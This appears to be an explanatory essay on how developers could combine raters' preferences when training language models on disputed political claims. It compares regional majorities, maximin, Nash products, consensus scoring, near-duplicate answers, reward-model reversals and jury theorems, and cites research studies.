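| 101 | 79% | 49% |
| 421 | 95% | 86% |

For a 95% chance of the right label, the developer would need about 700 raters in each region, or 3,500 in all.

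Small panels would also change which answer the trained model ranks first. Suppose the developer recruits five raters in each region, collects many such labels and fits a reward model to them. B beats A in 52% of the labels comparing the two, C beats A in 52%, and C beats B in 81%. The reward model ranks C first, with an average win rate of 0.67, and B last, with 0.36. It ranks B first only when panels have a little over 100 raters per region, or more than 500 per comparison. With smaller panels, a developer who believed it was counting regions equally would have trained a model to report the dispute.

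Regional reward models can share judgements across similar prompts, but if a region's majority is 54%, an error of just over four percentage points would still flip its vote. Such a narrow majority also makes the rule easy to influence. In a panel of 420, 17 raters who switch sides, through carelessness or coordination, can reverse the region's vote and change the answer that users everywhere receive.

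### Should regions have equal standing?

One argument for the regional rule rests on raters' authority as representatives. Coyne compares raters who stand for a population to a "mini-legislature". Many real legislatures represent territories as well as people, partly because the inhabitants of a country share laws, schools, media and a history. If a model describes that history to the whole world, it seems reasonable to give a small country some influence that doesn't depend on the size of its population.

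The rule can also keep one populous country from deciding the answers for everyone. In the second example, the large region supplies 540 million of the 720 million people who affirm the claim. With equal weights, it can't outvote four regions that disagree, however united its own people are. This argument supports equal weights or something close to them, but not population weights, which would give the large region complete control.

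Counting by region does not protect minorities within a region. A's supporters in regions 3 to 5 make up 34% of the people there and 20.4% of the whole population, yet the result would be the same if they all switched to B. A rule meant to protect small peoples may therefore fail those who have no state of their own, because a minority scattered across several countries can be outvoted in every one of them.

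Moving the boundaries between regions can also change the result. If regions 1 and 2 each split in two and every region still has one vote, A wins by four regions to three, even though nobody has moved or changed their mind. Splitting also increases a region's influence under square-root weights, because its two halves together have about 1.4 times its former weight. Population weights remove this advantage. But under any of these weights, someone can still change the result by redrawing borders so that opponents win a few regions overwhelmingly and lose the rest narrowly. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note that worst-case results like theirs capture the potential effects of such gerrymandering.

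A developer could choose its own regional borders, whereas politicians have to fight over real ones. Countries, language areas and sales regions would give different winners, and the developer could see the winner under each map before choosing one. It would also have to decide which region a contested territory belongs to, which may be what the user asked.

Places without the product have no vote. If the developer withdrew from region 5, A and B would tie at two regions each. If it withdrew from region 4 as well, A would win. So entering or leaving a market could change how the model describes a dispute to everyone else, and a government that blocks the product would take away its own people's vote. Distant regions with no stake in the dispute would still each have a full vote.

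These objections seem stronger for disputed facts than for customs. What most people in a place think of a greeting may determine whether it is polite, but opinion doesn't determine whether an event happened. A majority of regions is also in no better position to know what happened than a majority of people.

### A separate default for each region

The developer could avoid the vote between regions by setting a default answer for each region, instead of a single target, and showing users the one for the place they are in. In the five-region example, users in regions 1 and 2 would read A and everyone else would read B. If everyone used the model, 64.4% of people would get their first choice, compared with 52.4% if A were the answer everywhere. But 28.4% would get their last choice, whereas nobody would if the model reported the dispute.

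*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes a research version of the first step. The team trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada on comparisons from PRISM. Several other countries had too few participants.

Their method starts from a general reward model. It keeps only the comparisons on which a country's raters disagree with that model, which removes between half and two thirds of the data. It then gives less weight to the comparisons with the largest disagreement. With the smaller of two reward models they tested, the general version predicted the choices of a country's raters 58.6% of the time on average. Ordinary training on all the country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the tuned version of the new method reached 63.4%.

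The gains are modest, and for political claims the weighting is a serious limitation. Oh and colleagues give less weight to large gaps between a country's raters and the general model because these may reflect errors or extreme views, but they may also show where people in that country see a dispute differently. On comparisons where local raters disagreed with the general model, the tuned regional models matched the raters only 28.7% of the time. Oh and colleagues don't treat a higher figure as necessarily better, because the model might then be too biased towards one country's views.

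Regional defaults work well for spelling, units of measurement and forms of address. But if they were used for a territorial claim, people on each side of the border would read that their own side is right. The minority in each region would still get the majority's answer, and would be less likely to see any other.

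## Rules that protect the worst-served group

Separate defaults avoid having to choose between regions, but they don't provide one answer for everyone. A developer who wants a single answer can keep a separate score for each group and pay special attention to the lowest. The regional majority rule doesn't do this, and in the five-region example it picks B even though 80% of people in regions 1 and 2 put B last.

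### Combining group scores

The table gives each answer's Borda score within the regions, followed by three ways of combining the five regional scores.

| Answer | Regions 1 and 2 | Regions 3, 4 and 5 | Average | Lowest score | Product of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.524 | 0.34 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.576 | 0.56 | 0.063 |

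The maximin rule picks the answer whose lowest group score is highest. The lowest scores are 0.34 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.56 for C, so the rule picks C and the model would report the dispute.

The Nash product multiplies the group scores and also picks C. (Nash learning is a different method.) Multiplication favours equality, so an answer worth 2 to each of two people beats one worth 3 to one and 1 to the other, by 4 to 3. Unlike maximin, the Nash product also counts gains to groups that are already doing well. Suppose one answer scores 0.57 in all five regions, while another scores 0.56 in one region and 0.90 in the other four. Maximin picks the first answer because its lowest score is 0.01 higher, but the Nash product favours the second by 0.37 to 0.06.

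Group-aware consensus scores an answer by multiplying together the share of each group that endorses it when asked about it alone. Rankings don't contain this information, because a person's second choice may be acceptable to them or only less bad than their third. C gets a perfect score of 1 if everyone in the five regions accepts their first two choices, but A wins if people accept only their first. To win, C needs the endorsement of about 39% of the people who rank it second.

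The pooled average also picks C on these ballots, so they don't show what the extra protection changes. If instead three regions voted like region 1 and two like region 3, the average would favour A by 0.616 to 0.584, but maximin and the Nash product would still pick C.

There are also compromises between the average and the minimum. Srewa and colleagues build on a 2024 formula by Chanwoo Park and others:

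combined score = (1/α) × ln(average over groups of e^(α × group score))

When α is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As α becomes more negative, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. In the altered example, A still beats C by 0.590 to 0.584 when α is −1, but C wins by 0.584 to 0.564 when α is −2. The developer has to decide which value of α is fair, since the formula works with any of them.

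All these rules need scores that mean the same thing in every group. Reward models don't guarantee this, because training determines only the differences between scores. If one region's reward model scored every answer 10 points lower than the other regions' models did, that region would usually look worst off whatever the AI wrote, and maximin would follow its ranking. The developer can avoid this by converting scores to win rates before applying the rule. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that the Nash product also requires every score to be above zero.

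### Training on the lowest score

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied maximin to language models in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF. According to Srewa and colleagues, it trains one reward model per group and updates the language model at each step using only the group doing worst. Another 2024 method, group robust preference optimisation, works similarly but without reward models, giving more weight to groups whose comparisons the language model fits badly.

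Taken literally, maximin can favour a mixture of answers. In the five-region example, a model that always reports the dispute leaves regions 3 to 5 at 0.56 and regions 1 and 2 at 0.60. A model that denied the claim 7% of the time and reported the dispute otherwise would bring both groups to about 0.563. The gain is tiny and the model would contradict itself, so a developer would do better to require one fixed answer.

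The developer must also decide whether to identify the worst-served group for each question separately or across many questions. Suppose two groups disagree about two questions, and on each question a partisan answer scores 0.9 with one group and 0.1 with the other, while a compromise scores 0.4 with both. Applied to each question separately, maximin selects the compromise both times. Applied to each group's average over the two questions, it gives each group its preferred answer once, because both groups then average 0.5. That trade seems sensible for matters of taste, but few people would accept a wrong answer about their own border in exchange for a favourable answer to another question.

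Ordinary comparisons may not show that raters care about this kind of balance. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two goods and two people, where each question is about who should receive one of the goods. A rater who values equality wants each person to get one, but that gives them no reason to prefer either person when they see only one good.

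### Experiments with countries and survey groups

In their 2025 evaluation, Srewa and colleagues treated countries as groups and used federated training, in which each group keeps its own data and sends only scores to the developer. They gave the model, Gemma 2 2B, multiple-choice questions from Pew's international surveys, and it ranked the options by how likely a typical group was to choose them. Each country then scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the country's own.

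Besides the average and the minimum, they tested adaptive weights, which depend on a running average h of each group's past scores:

weight of a group ∝ e^((1 − h) / 0.1)

A group with a past average of 0.4 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.5. Every group keeps some influence, and if all groups are doing about equally well, the method works like a plain average.

When training rewarded the ranking score directly, averaging gave an overall score of 0.58 and a score of 0.47 for the worst-served country. Taking the minimum, which was supposed to protect that country, lowered both scores, to 0.53 and 0.44. Adaptive weighting had the best overall score, 0.61, but left the worst-served country at 0.45. The researchers conclude that adaptive weighting helps the worst-served groups, but on this measure plain averaging helped them slightly more.

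The 2026 study, which named the adaptive method APPA, has stronger evidence. Srewa and colleagues trained three small models on the international surveys and on OpinionQA, a set of American surveys whose respondents include groups such as Republicans, Protestants and people in the South. The table shows the overall ranking score, then the score of the worst-served group.

| Groups and model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive weights |
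|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma 2 2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma 2 2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

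The study's headline gain for the worst-served group, up to 28% over averaging, comes from the first row, where the score rises from 0.359 to 0.461. But Gemma already scored 0.434 for its worst-served country before this training, so averaging had lowered the score, and much of the gain comes from avoiding that drop. Among American groups, adaptive weighting raised the lowest score by only 0.006 to 0.020. With Gemma, it also lowered the overall score from 0.518 to 0.503. The minimum rule gave the worst-served American group a slightly higher score than adaptive weighting did in two of the three models, but its overall score with Llama was much lower.

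In five of the six rows, adaptive weighting also beat averaging on the overall score. The rule alone can't explain this, because with perfect training, a model trained to maximise the average would have the highest average. The differences must partly reflect how easily these small models learned from each reward, and larger models might behave differently. The target opinions came from another model's predictions, because many countries had answered only some of the questions.

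### Written principles chosen by consensus

Group-aware consensus has already been used in training a model, though people voted on principles instead of answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The project recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's.

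The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible. An algorithm then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement.

This score can differ a lot from overall support. Suppose the larger of two groups has 90% of the participants. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small group accept a statement, it has 87.5% support overall but a consensus score of 0.19. A statement accepted by 80% of each group has lower overall support, at 80%, but a higher score of 0.64.

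The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the principles Anthropic already used. The lowest accepted score was 0.723. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles, such as choosing the answer that is most fair and impartial. They then trained two models, one on these principles and one on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. In this kind of training, an AI judge uses the principles to compare answers.

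The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, nationality and religion. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding. But the public's model matched the political opinions of Americans slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

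Requiring consensus also left the hardest conflict unresolved. One statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the researchers dropped both. The model still has to answer questions where the two values conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to it.

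### What one comparison per rater cannot show

A developer that knows each rater's region can estimate regional scores from one comparison per rater by pooling the comparisons within each region. But if it doesn't know which raters belong to the same group, it can't tell whether an answer serves some group badly. The same problem can arise within a region that has its own minorities.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that all split evenly between answers y and z when each rater makes one forced choice:

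| Population | Raters who change their answer when asked again | Raters who choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between y and z | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer y and half firmly prefer z | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same raters again reveals the firm split, and letting them abstain reveals the lack of a preference. To measure how much of the disagreement is lasting, the developer can calculate:

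lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two raters disagree − rate at which a rater contradicts their own earlier answer)

For the firm split this is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1. If raters contradict themselves 20% of the time, it is 0.6. The formula assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. But raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their opinions look firmer than they are.

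Asking raters two different comparisons can reveal more than asking the same one twice. Suppose half of raters choose the affirming answer to each of two prompts about the same dispute. If raters form two firm camps, about 50% choose it both times, but if everyone chooses at random, only about 25% do. Ge and colleagues show more generally that one comparison per rater is enough to find the answer with the highest average value, but not to learn how unequally that value is spread. Two comparisons per rater reveal the full distribution of preferences, as does a single comparison that raters answer only if their preference is strong.

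These results depend on strong assumptions. Ge and colleagues represent each answer as a list of numbers and each rater as a list of weights on those numbers, and they give every rater's weights the same overall size. This means no rater can care more than everyone else about everything, which rules out much of the hidden intensity that makes averages hard to recover. The developer must also have many raters and be able to find pairs of answers that differ in any direction it wants to test.

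### Small groups, boundaries and caution

A rule that protects the worst-served group can give a very small group a veto. For example, a sixth region with 1% of the total population might join the five, and everyone there might rank the answers B, A, C because they find a report of the dispute evasive. C's lowest score would then drop to zero, so maximin would switch from C to A. The Nash product would do the same, because a single zero score makes C's product zero. Under the pooled average, C would still win easily.

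The developer can soften this effect by raising each region's score to the power of its population share before multiplying. If 10% of people in the sixth region rank C second instead of last, C wins again under this weighted product, by 0.56 to 0.48, while maximin still picks A. Under the weighted product, a region can veto an option only if everyone in it ranks that option last, and a developer could remove even that veto by setting a small minimum score.

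Groups might also exaggerate to gain a veto. This is easy with free ratings, because a region can give its favourite answer 10 and everything else 0. Borda scores make it harder, because each region's scores always average one half. In the original five-region example, A's supporters can't make A win under maximin by falsely ranking C last, however many of them try. If more than about 63% of them do, B wins. Under the pooled average, the same tactic makes A win once about 20% take part.

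These rules are meant to give groups some power to block, so the harder question is which groups should have it. In the altered example where three regions vote like region 1, maximin picks C if each region is a group, but it picks A if the whole population is one group, because the lowest score is then the pooled average. Splitting a region into two identical halves doesn't affect maximin, but it can reverse a regional vote. It also affects group-aware consensus, where a score of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in each of two groups, or about 94% in each of five.

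Huang and colleagues grouped people by their votes, so they didn't have to choose demographic categories. But a minority whose members are spread across both opinion groups gets no separate protection. If the groups are opposing political camps, the rule comes close to requiring approval from each side.

Training a separate reward model for each group of raters can reduce unequal treatment even when the groups are identified imperfectly. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, of whom a third preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. An algorithm that tried to recover these groups scored 0.443 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Even so, training a separate reward model for each recovered group reduced the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served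 groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. However, the single reward model was a weak baseline, since it predicted only 46.9% of choices, less than a coin toss would. The study also didn't combine the separate models into one target, which would bring back the conflict between groups.

Another objection is that these rules favour cautious answers. On the five-region ballots, C would win under maximin even if people like those in regions 3 to 5 were only 1% of the population. That is reasonable if the small group has a real claim to the territory, but not if it denies something that plainly happened. But the rules don't always favour caution. In the six-region example, the report of the dispute loses under maximin because one group hates it.

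Collective Constitutional AI gives mixed evidence on this point. The public's model declined political questions more often, but it answered some factual questions more directly. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model answered no and explained why, while the model with Anthropic's principles declined to take a position. When asked whether climate change is real, the public's model answered that there is an overwhelming scientific consensus that it is, but added that it made no judgement of its own.

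## How candidate answers and training change the result

So far, every rule has had the same three answers to choose from. If the language model never writes one of them, the same rule can pick a different winner. In the five-region example, the rules pick these answers:

| Candidates | Pooled average | Pairwise majority | Regional majority | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | C | A | B | C |
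| A and C | A | A | C | A |
| A and B | A | A | B | A |
| B and C | C | C | B | C |

Without B, the denial, the pooled average switches from C to A. B could never have won under that rule, but C led because of its large win over B. A developer might therefore choose the pooled average because it favours a report of the dispute, and still end up with a model that affirms the claim, only because no rater saw a denial.

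### Answers that raters never see

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined how much of the range of human preferences models cover. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values, two of them opposed and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

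The analysis used two scales that summarise differences in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Each person's score was the average of their choices. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and an AI judge placed those answers on the same scales.

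In all five countries, people's scores varied widely around the middle. The models' scores in English nearly all fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on each scale. This figure measures overlap in general values, not the share of answers people liked. The models leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so it may understate how content people are with what models already write.

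This lean affects training because developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times. When models gave four answers to each prompt, on average only 15% of prompts got at least one answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% got at least one that expressed survival values. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, but raters can't show that preference if all the candidates are secular.

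To address this, the researchers had one model write four answers at once and told it that the answers should represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction didn't mention any particular values, yet coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could learn each set of values from such candidates. They used prompts from PRISM, and an AI judge picked whichever candidate came closer to the value being taught. With ordinary candidates, even ones from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions on that value only about as often as expected by chance. With deliberately different candidates, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the choice of candidates limits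 what a model can learn, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the trained models, because the same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results.

Meta used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can test different aggregation rules on real disagreements.

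Asking a model for diverse answers about a disputed political claim makes it more likely that raters see answers that affirm the claim, deny it and report the dispute. But somebody still has to decide which answers raters should see. If a model has to give varied answers to a question with a well-established answer, some of them will be false, and raters may vote for those.

### Near-copies of the same answer

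Candidates can also be unbalanced because a model writes one answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of versions often reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the answers as much as what people want. Suppose five paraphrases of A join the three candidates, and raters split evenly between any two versions of A. The Borda scores become:

- A: (5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.524) / 7 = 0.507
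- C: (6 × 0.476 + 0.676) / 7 = 0.505
- B: (6 × 0.476 + 0.324) / 7 = 0.454

A now wins under the pooled average, although nobody has changed their mind. Five paraphrases of C would also make A win, by 0.524 to 0.522, because copies of either A or C make C's comparisons with B a smaller part of the average. A overtakes C whenever denials make up less than about 14% of the candidates.

Pairwise and regional majorities don't change, because each paraphrase of A does exactly as well against B and C as A does. Maximin is more sensitive than the pooled average, since two paraphrases of A are enough to change its result from C to A. Copies can also affect Copeland's rule if the majorities form a cycle. On the altered ballots, where each answer wins one contest, a single copy of A gives B a second win and makes B the winner. Exact copies don't affect the result of Nash learning, but approximate copies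 can.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward-model training is sensitive to near-copies of answers, and they propose a correction. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other candidate, and training multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both answers. If A, B and C each cover a third of the space, six versions of A share one third. C then wins by the same margin as with one version of A.

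The correction depends heavily on how the developer measures similarity. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, answers at three corners of a square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the third answer gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025, while the other two weights barely change. This uneven split does no harm if the two neighbours mean the same thing, but a measure based on wording might put "the territory belongs to X" right beside "the territory does not belong to X". If the denial were left with a weight of 0.025, A would beat C again.

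The proof rules out such cases by assuming that every rater values nearby answers almost equally. It also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in practice a developer may use each answer only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, which again requires a measure of similarity. As Halpern and colleagues put it, developers using the method no longer have to find duplicates but must specify when two answers count as close.

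Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions that featured romance had the highest average score, but adding near-copies put those that featured art first. With the new weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. The test used one prompt and simulated raters, so it doesn't show how often near-copies cause this problem in real datasets.

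### When the reward model reverses a unanimous preference

If a reward model can give each answer any score, as the Borda result assumes, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. But a real reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, so it can't adjust one score without affecting others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model can then score one answer below another even though every rater prefers it. They studied a simple reward model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed numbers describing it, where training changes only the weights.

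An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen. Each answer has two scores, one for detail and one for politeness. All raters care twice as much about politeness as about detail.

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Value to every rater | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
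| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.094 |

Everyone prefers answer 3 to answer 2, but the trained model ranks answer 2 higher. In this example the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, so putting more weight on politeness leaves less for detail. Two of the three comparisons involve answer 1, which stands out mainly for its detail. Training therefore gives detail a weight of 0.998 and politeness only 0.055. These weights make the model more confident about the two large differences but wrong about the small one between answers 2 and 3.

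Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Ge and colleagues' proof has no explicit limit, but disagreement between raters creates one. In their construction, two camps of raters rank six answers and disagree about every pair except one. A large weight that suits one camp is heavily penalised by the other, so training keeps the weights small and uses them on the disputed pairs. The result reverses the one preference that both camps share. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains an incorrect value, but that it can be corrected and the theorem stands.

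The theorem's assumptions are narrower than normal practice. Ge and colleagues hold the description of each answer fixed, whereas developers often train it together with the weights. The theorem also assumes that a formula of the same simple kind can reproduce each rater's ranking. But more flexible models can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks with one hidden layer. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Dong and colleagues add that training the description and the score together isn't guaranteed to find the best level of detail.

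These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. Nasipuri and colleagues looked for such cases in real data, where each person in a group of five had ranked the same four AI-written statements on a question for public debate. They fitted the simple kind of reward model to 500 questions at a time. The model reversed 2.2% of the preferences that all five people shared and 22.7% of those that only a majority held. A different fitting method, which directly penalises reversals, cut these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. The researchers counted reversals in the same comparisons they had used for fitting, so the improvement might be smaller on new answers.

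Complete agreement is rare in a large rater pool and almost impossible on a disputed political claim, so the reversed majorities seem the more serious problem in those cases. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when a few written principles replace the raters. A reward model could then score an answer higher even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

Taking a majority vote on each pair of answers first doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that, with this simple kind of reward model, no rule that uses only those majority choices can always respect unanimous preferences. They propose a rule that can, because it also takes unanimous preferences into account. It fills the ranking from the top, each time picking the answer with the most majority wins among those the reward model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Alternatively,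 a developer could balance the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the simple model respects unanimity if differences between answers are all the same size and point in every direction equally often, though it can still override majorities.

### How training widens small gaps

Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of training the language model on the reward model's scores, though real training only approximates it:

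trained probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y. Here β measures how strongly training favours high scores, whereas in the discussion of distortion it measured how reliable raters are. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model means a larger β.

If 55% of raters prefer y to z, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of y against z by e^(0.2β), which is about 1.2 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 20. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would choose y 55% of the time when β is 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time when β is 20.

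Such uniform answers aren't necessarily a fault, but they hide how close the raters' vote was. A model that affirms a claim 98% of the time may have learned from raters who nearly all agreed or who split 55 to 45.

The same thing happens to errors in the scores. In the original five-region example, most raters prefer A to C, but the reward model scores C slightly higher, by 0.14. The table shows how often the trained model would give A and C. One pair of columns assumes the starting model gave A, B and C equally often, and the other assumes it gave A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each.

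| β | A, equal start | C, equal start | A, start at 90% | C, start at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 40% | 91% | 6% |
| 5 | 31% | 63% | 89% | 10% |
| 20 | 6% | 94% | 52% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2% | 98% |

If the starting model is equally likely to affirm the claim or report the dispute, a slightly higher score for reporting the dispute and a β of 20 produce a model that almost always reports it. If the starting model strongly favours affirming the claim, the same scores and β produce a model that still affirms the claim slightly more often than it reports the dispute. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero probability, however highly the reward model scores it.

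## When a count of raters can settle a disputed political claim

After training, a model can give an answer nearly every time even if only a narrow majority of raters chose it. Whether that majority is a good reason to give the answer depends on why the developer asked the raters.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases its staff have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, deciding how a model should behave because they represent the public. In that role, their decision can bind the developer even if nobody can show that it is correct.

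Each role calls for different raters and a different way of combining their judgements:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | How to combine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who judge as its staff would | Compare with the staff's own answers | Majority vote, which staff may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Compare with known answers or with each other | Usually a majority vote |
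| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't test for agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Don't test for agreement | Open, with majority rule as a starting point |

A majority vote makes sense when dissent is mostly error, and percentages when the developer wants to measure opinion. When raters are counted because they have the authority to decide, Coyne leaves the rule open. Majority rule is the usual default, partly because people who lose one vote may win others, but a minority with very different views may need extra weight. Regional counts and rules that protect the worst-served group mainly belong in this third case, because they depend on a view about who is entitled to a say.

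Coyne also says that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. An ordinary group of crowd workers probably meets neither condition.

Real projects often combine features of several roles. The team behind OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote in 2022 that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The screening fit the aim, since these raters were extending the researchers' judgement. That year, Anthropic researchers instead let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but they also discussed hard cases with the workers in a chat channel. Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' independent judgement.

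Mixing roles does the most harm when a developer tells the public that the people decided. Suppose a developer recruits a representative sample from the five regions and announces that it will follow the majority. It then runs a routine quality check that drops raters who disagree too often with its staff, who happen to prefer a report of the dispute. If the check removes one in ten of A's supporters, A's share against C falls from 52.4% to 49.8%, and C becomes the majority's choice. The developer could still describe the result as a vote by people in every region. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that responsibility for the model's behaviour then seems to pass to the raters, although the developer kept most of the control.

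### How often a majority is right

If raters supply evidence about a fact, the developer needs to know how often their majority will be right. Condorcet worked this out in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each rater picks the correct answer with the same probability p, and the raters' errors are independent. With 101 raters, the chance that the majority is right is

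sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 101. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the pool grows. If each rater is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Adding raters then makes things worse, and with 1,001 of them the majority is almost always wrong.

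A 60–40 result looks the same whether the raters are usually right or usually wrong. To find out which, the developer has to test them on similar questions whose answers it already knows.

Counting by region doesn't help here. If 105 raters are each right 60% of the time, their overall majority is right about 98% of the time. If the developer divides them into five regional panels of 21 and gives each panel one vote, the result is right about 96% of the time.

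Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Raters who never meet may still tend to make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts at school or followed the same news.

Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, describe earlier work showing that a single influential source can cap a group's accuracy, however large the group is. Suppose 101 raters all follow one broadcaster. On each question, a rater has a 30% chance of repeating the broadcaster's view and otherwise judges alone. The broadcaster and raters who judge alone are each right 60% of the time. Each rater is therefore right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 62% of the time, compared with 98% if all of them judged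 alone. When the broadcaster is wrong, each rater has only a 42% chance of being right, so the majority nearly always repeats the error. With a million raters, the majority's accuracy would fall to 60%.

The same limit applies to shared evidence in general. Under fairly mild assumptions, a very large group's accuracy approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way. If the evidence is misleading 20% of the time and neutral 10%, even a very large group is right only 75% of the time.

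A source can also deliberately mislead a majority, even if everyone knows how the source works. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) gives an example similar to this one. Two policies are equally likely to be the better one, and a platform wants the first to win. When the first is better, the platform recommends it to everyone. When the second is better, the platform recommends it to 30% of voters and recommends the first to the other 70%. Each voter has good reason to follow the recommendation, because doing so makes them right 65% of the time. But the first policy always wins, so the majority is right only half the time.

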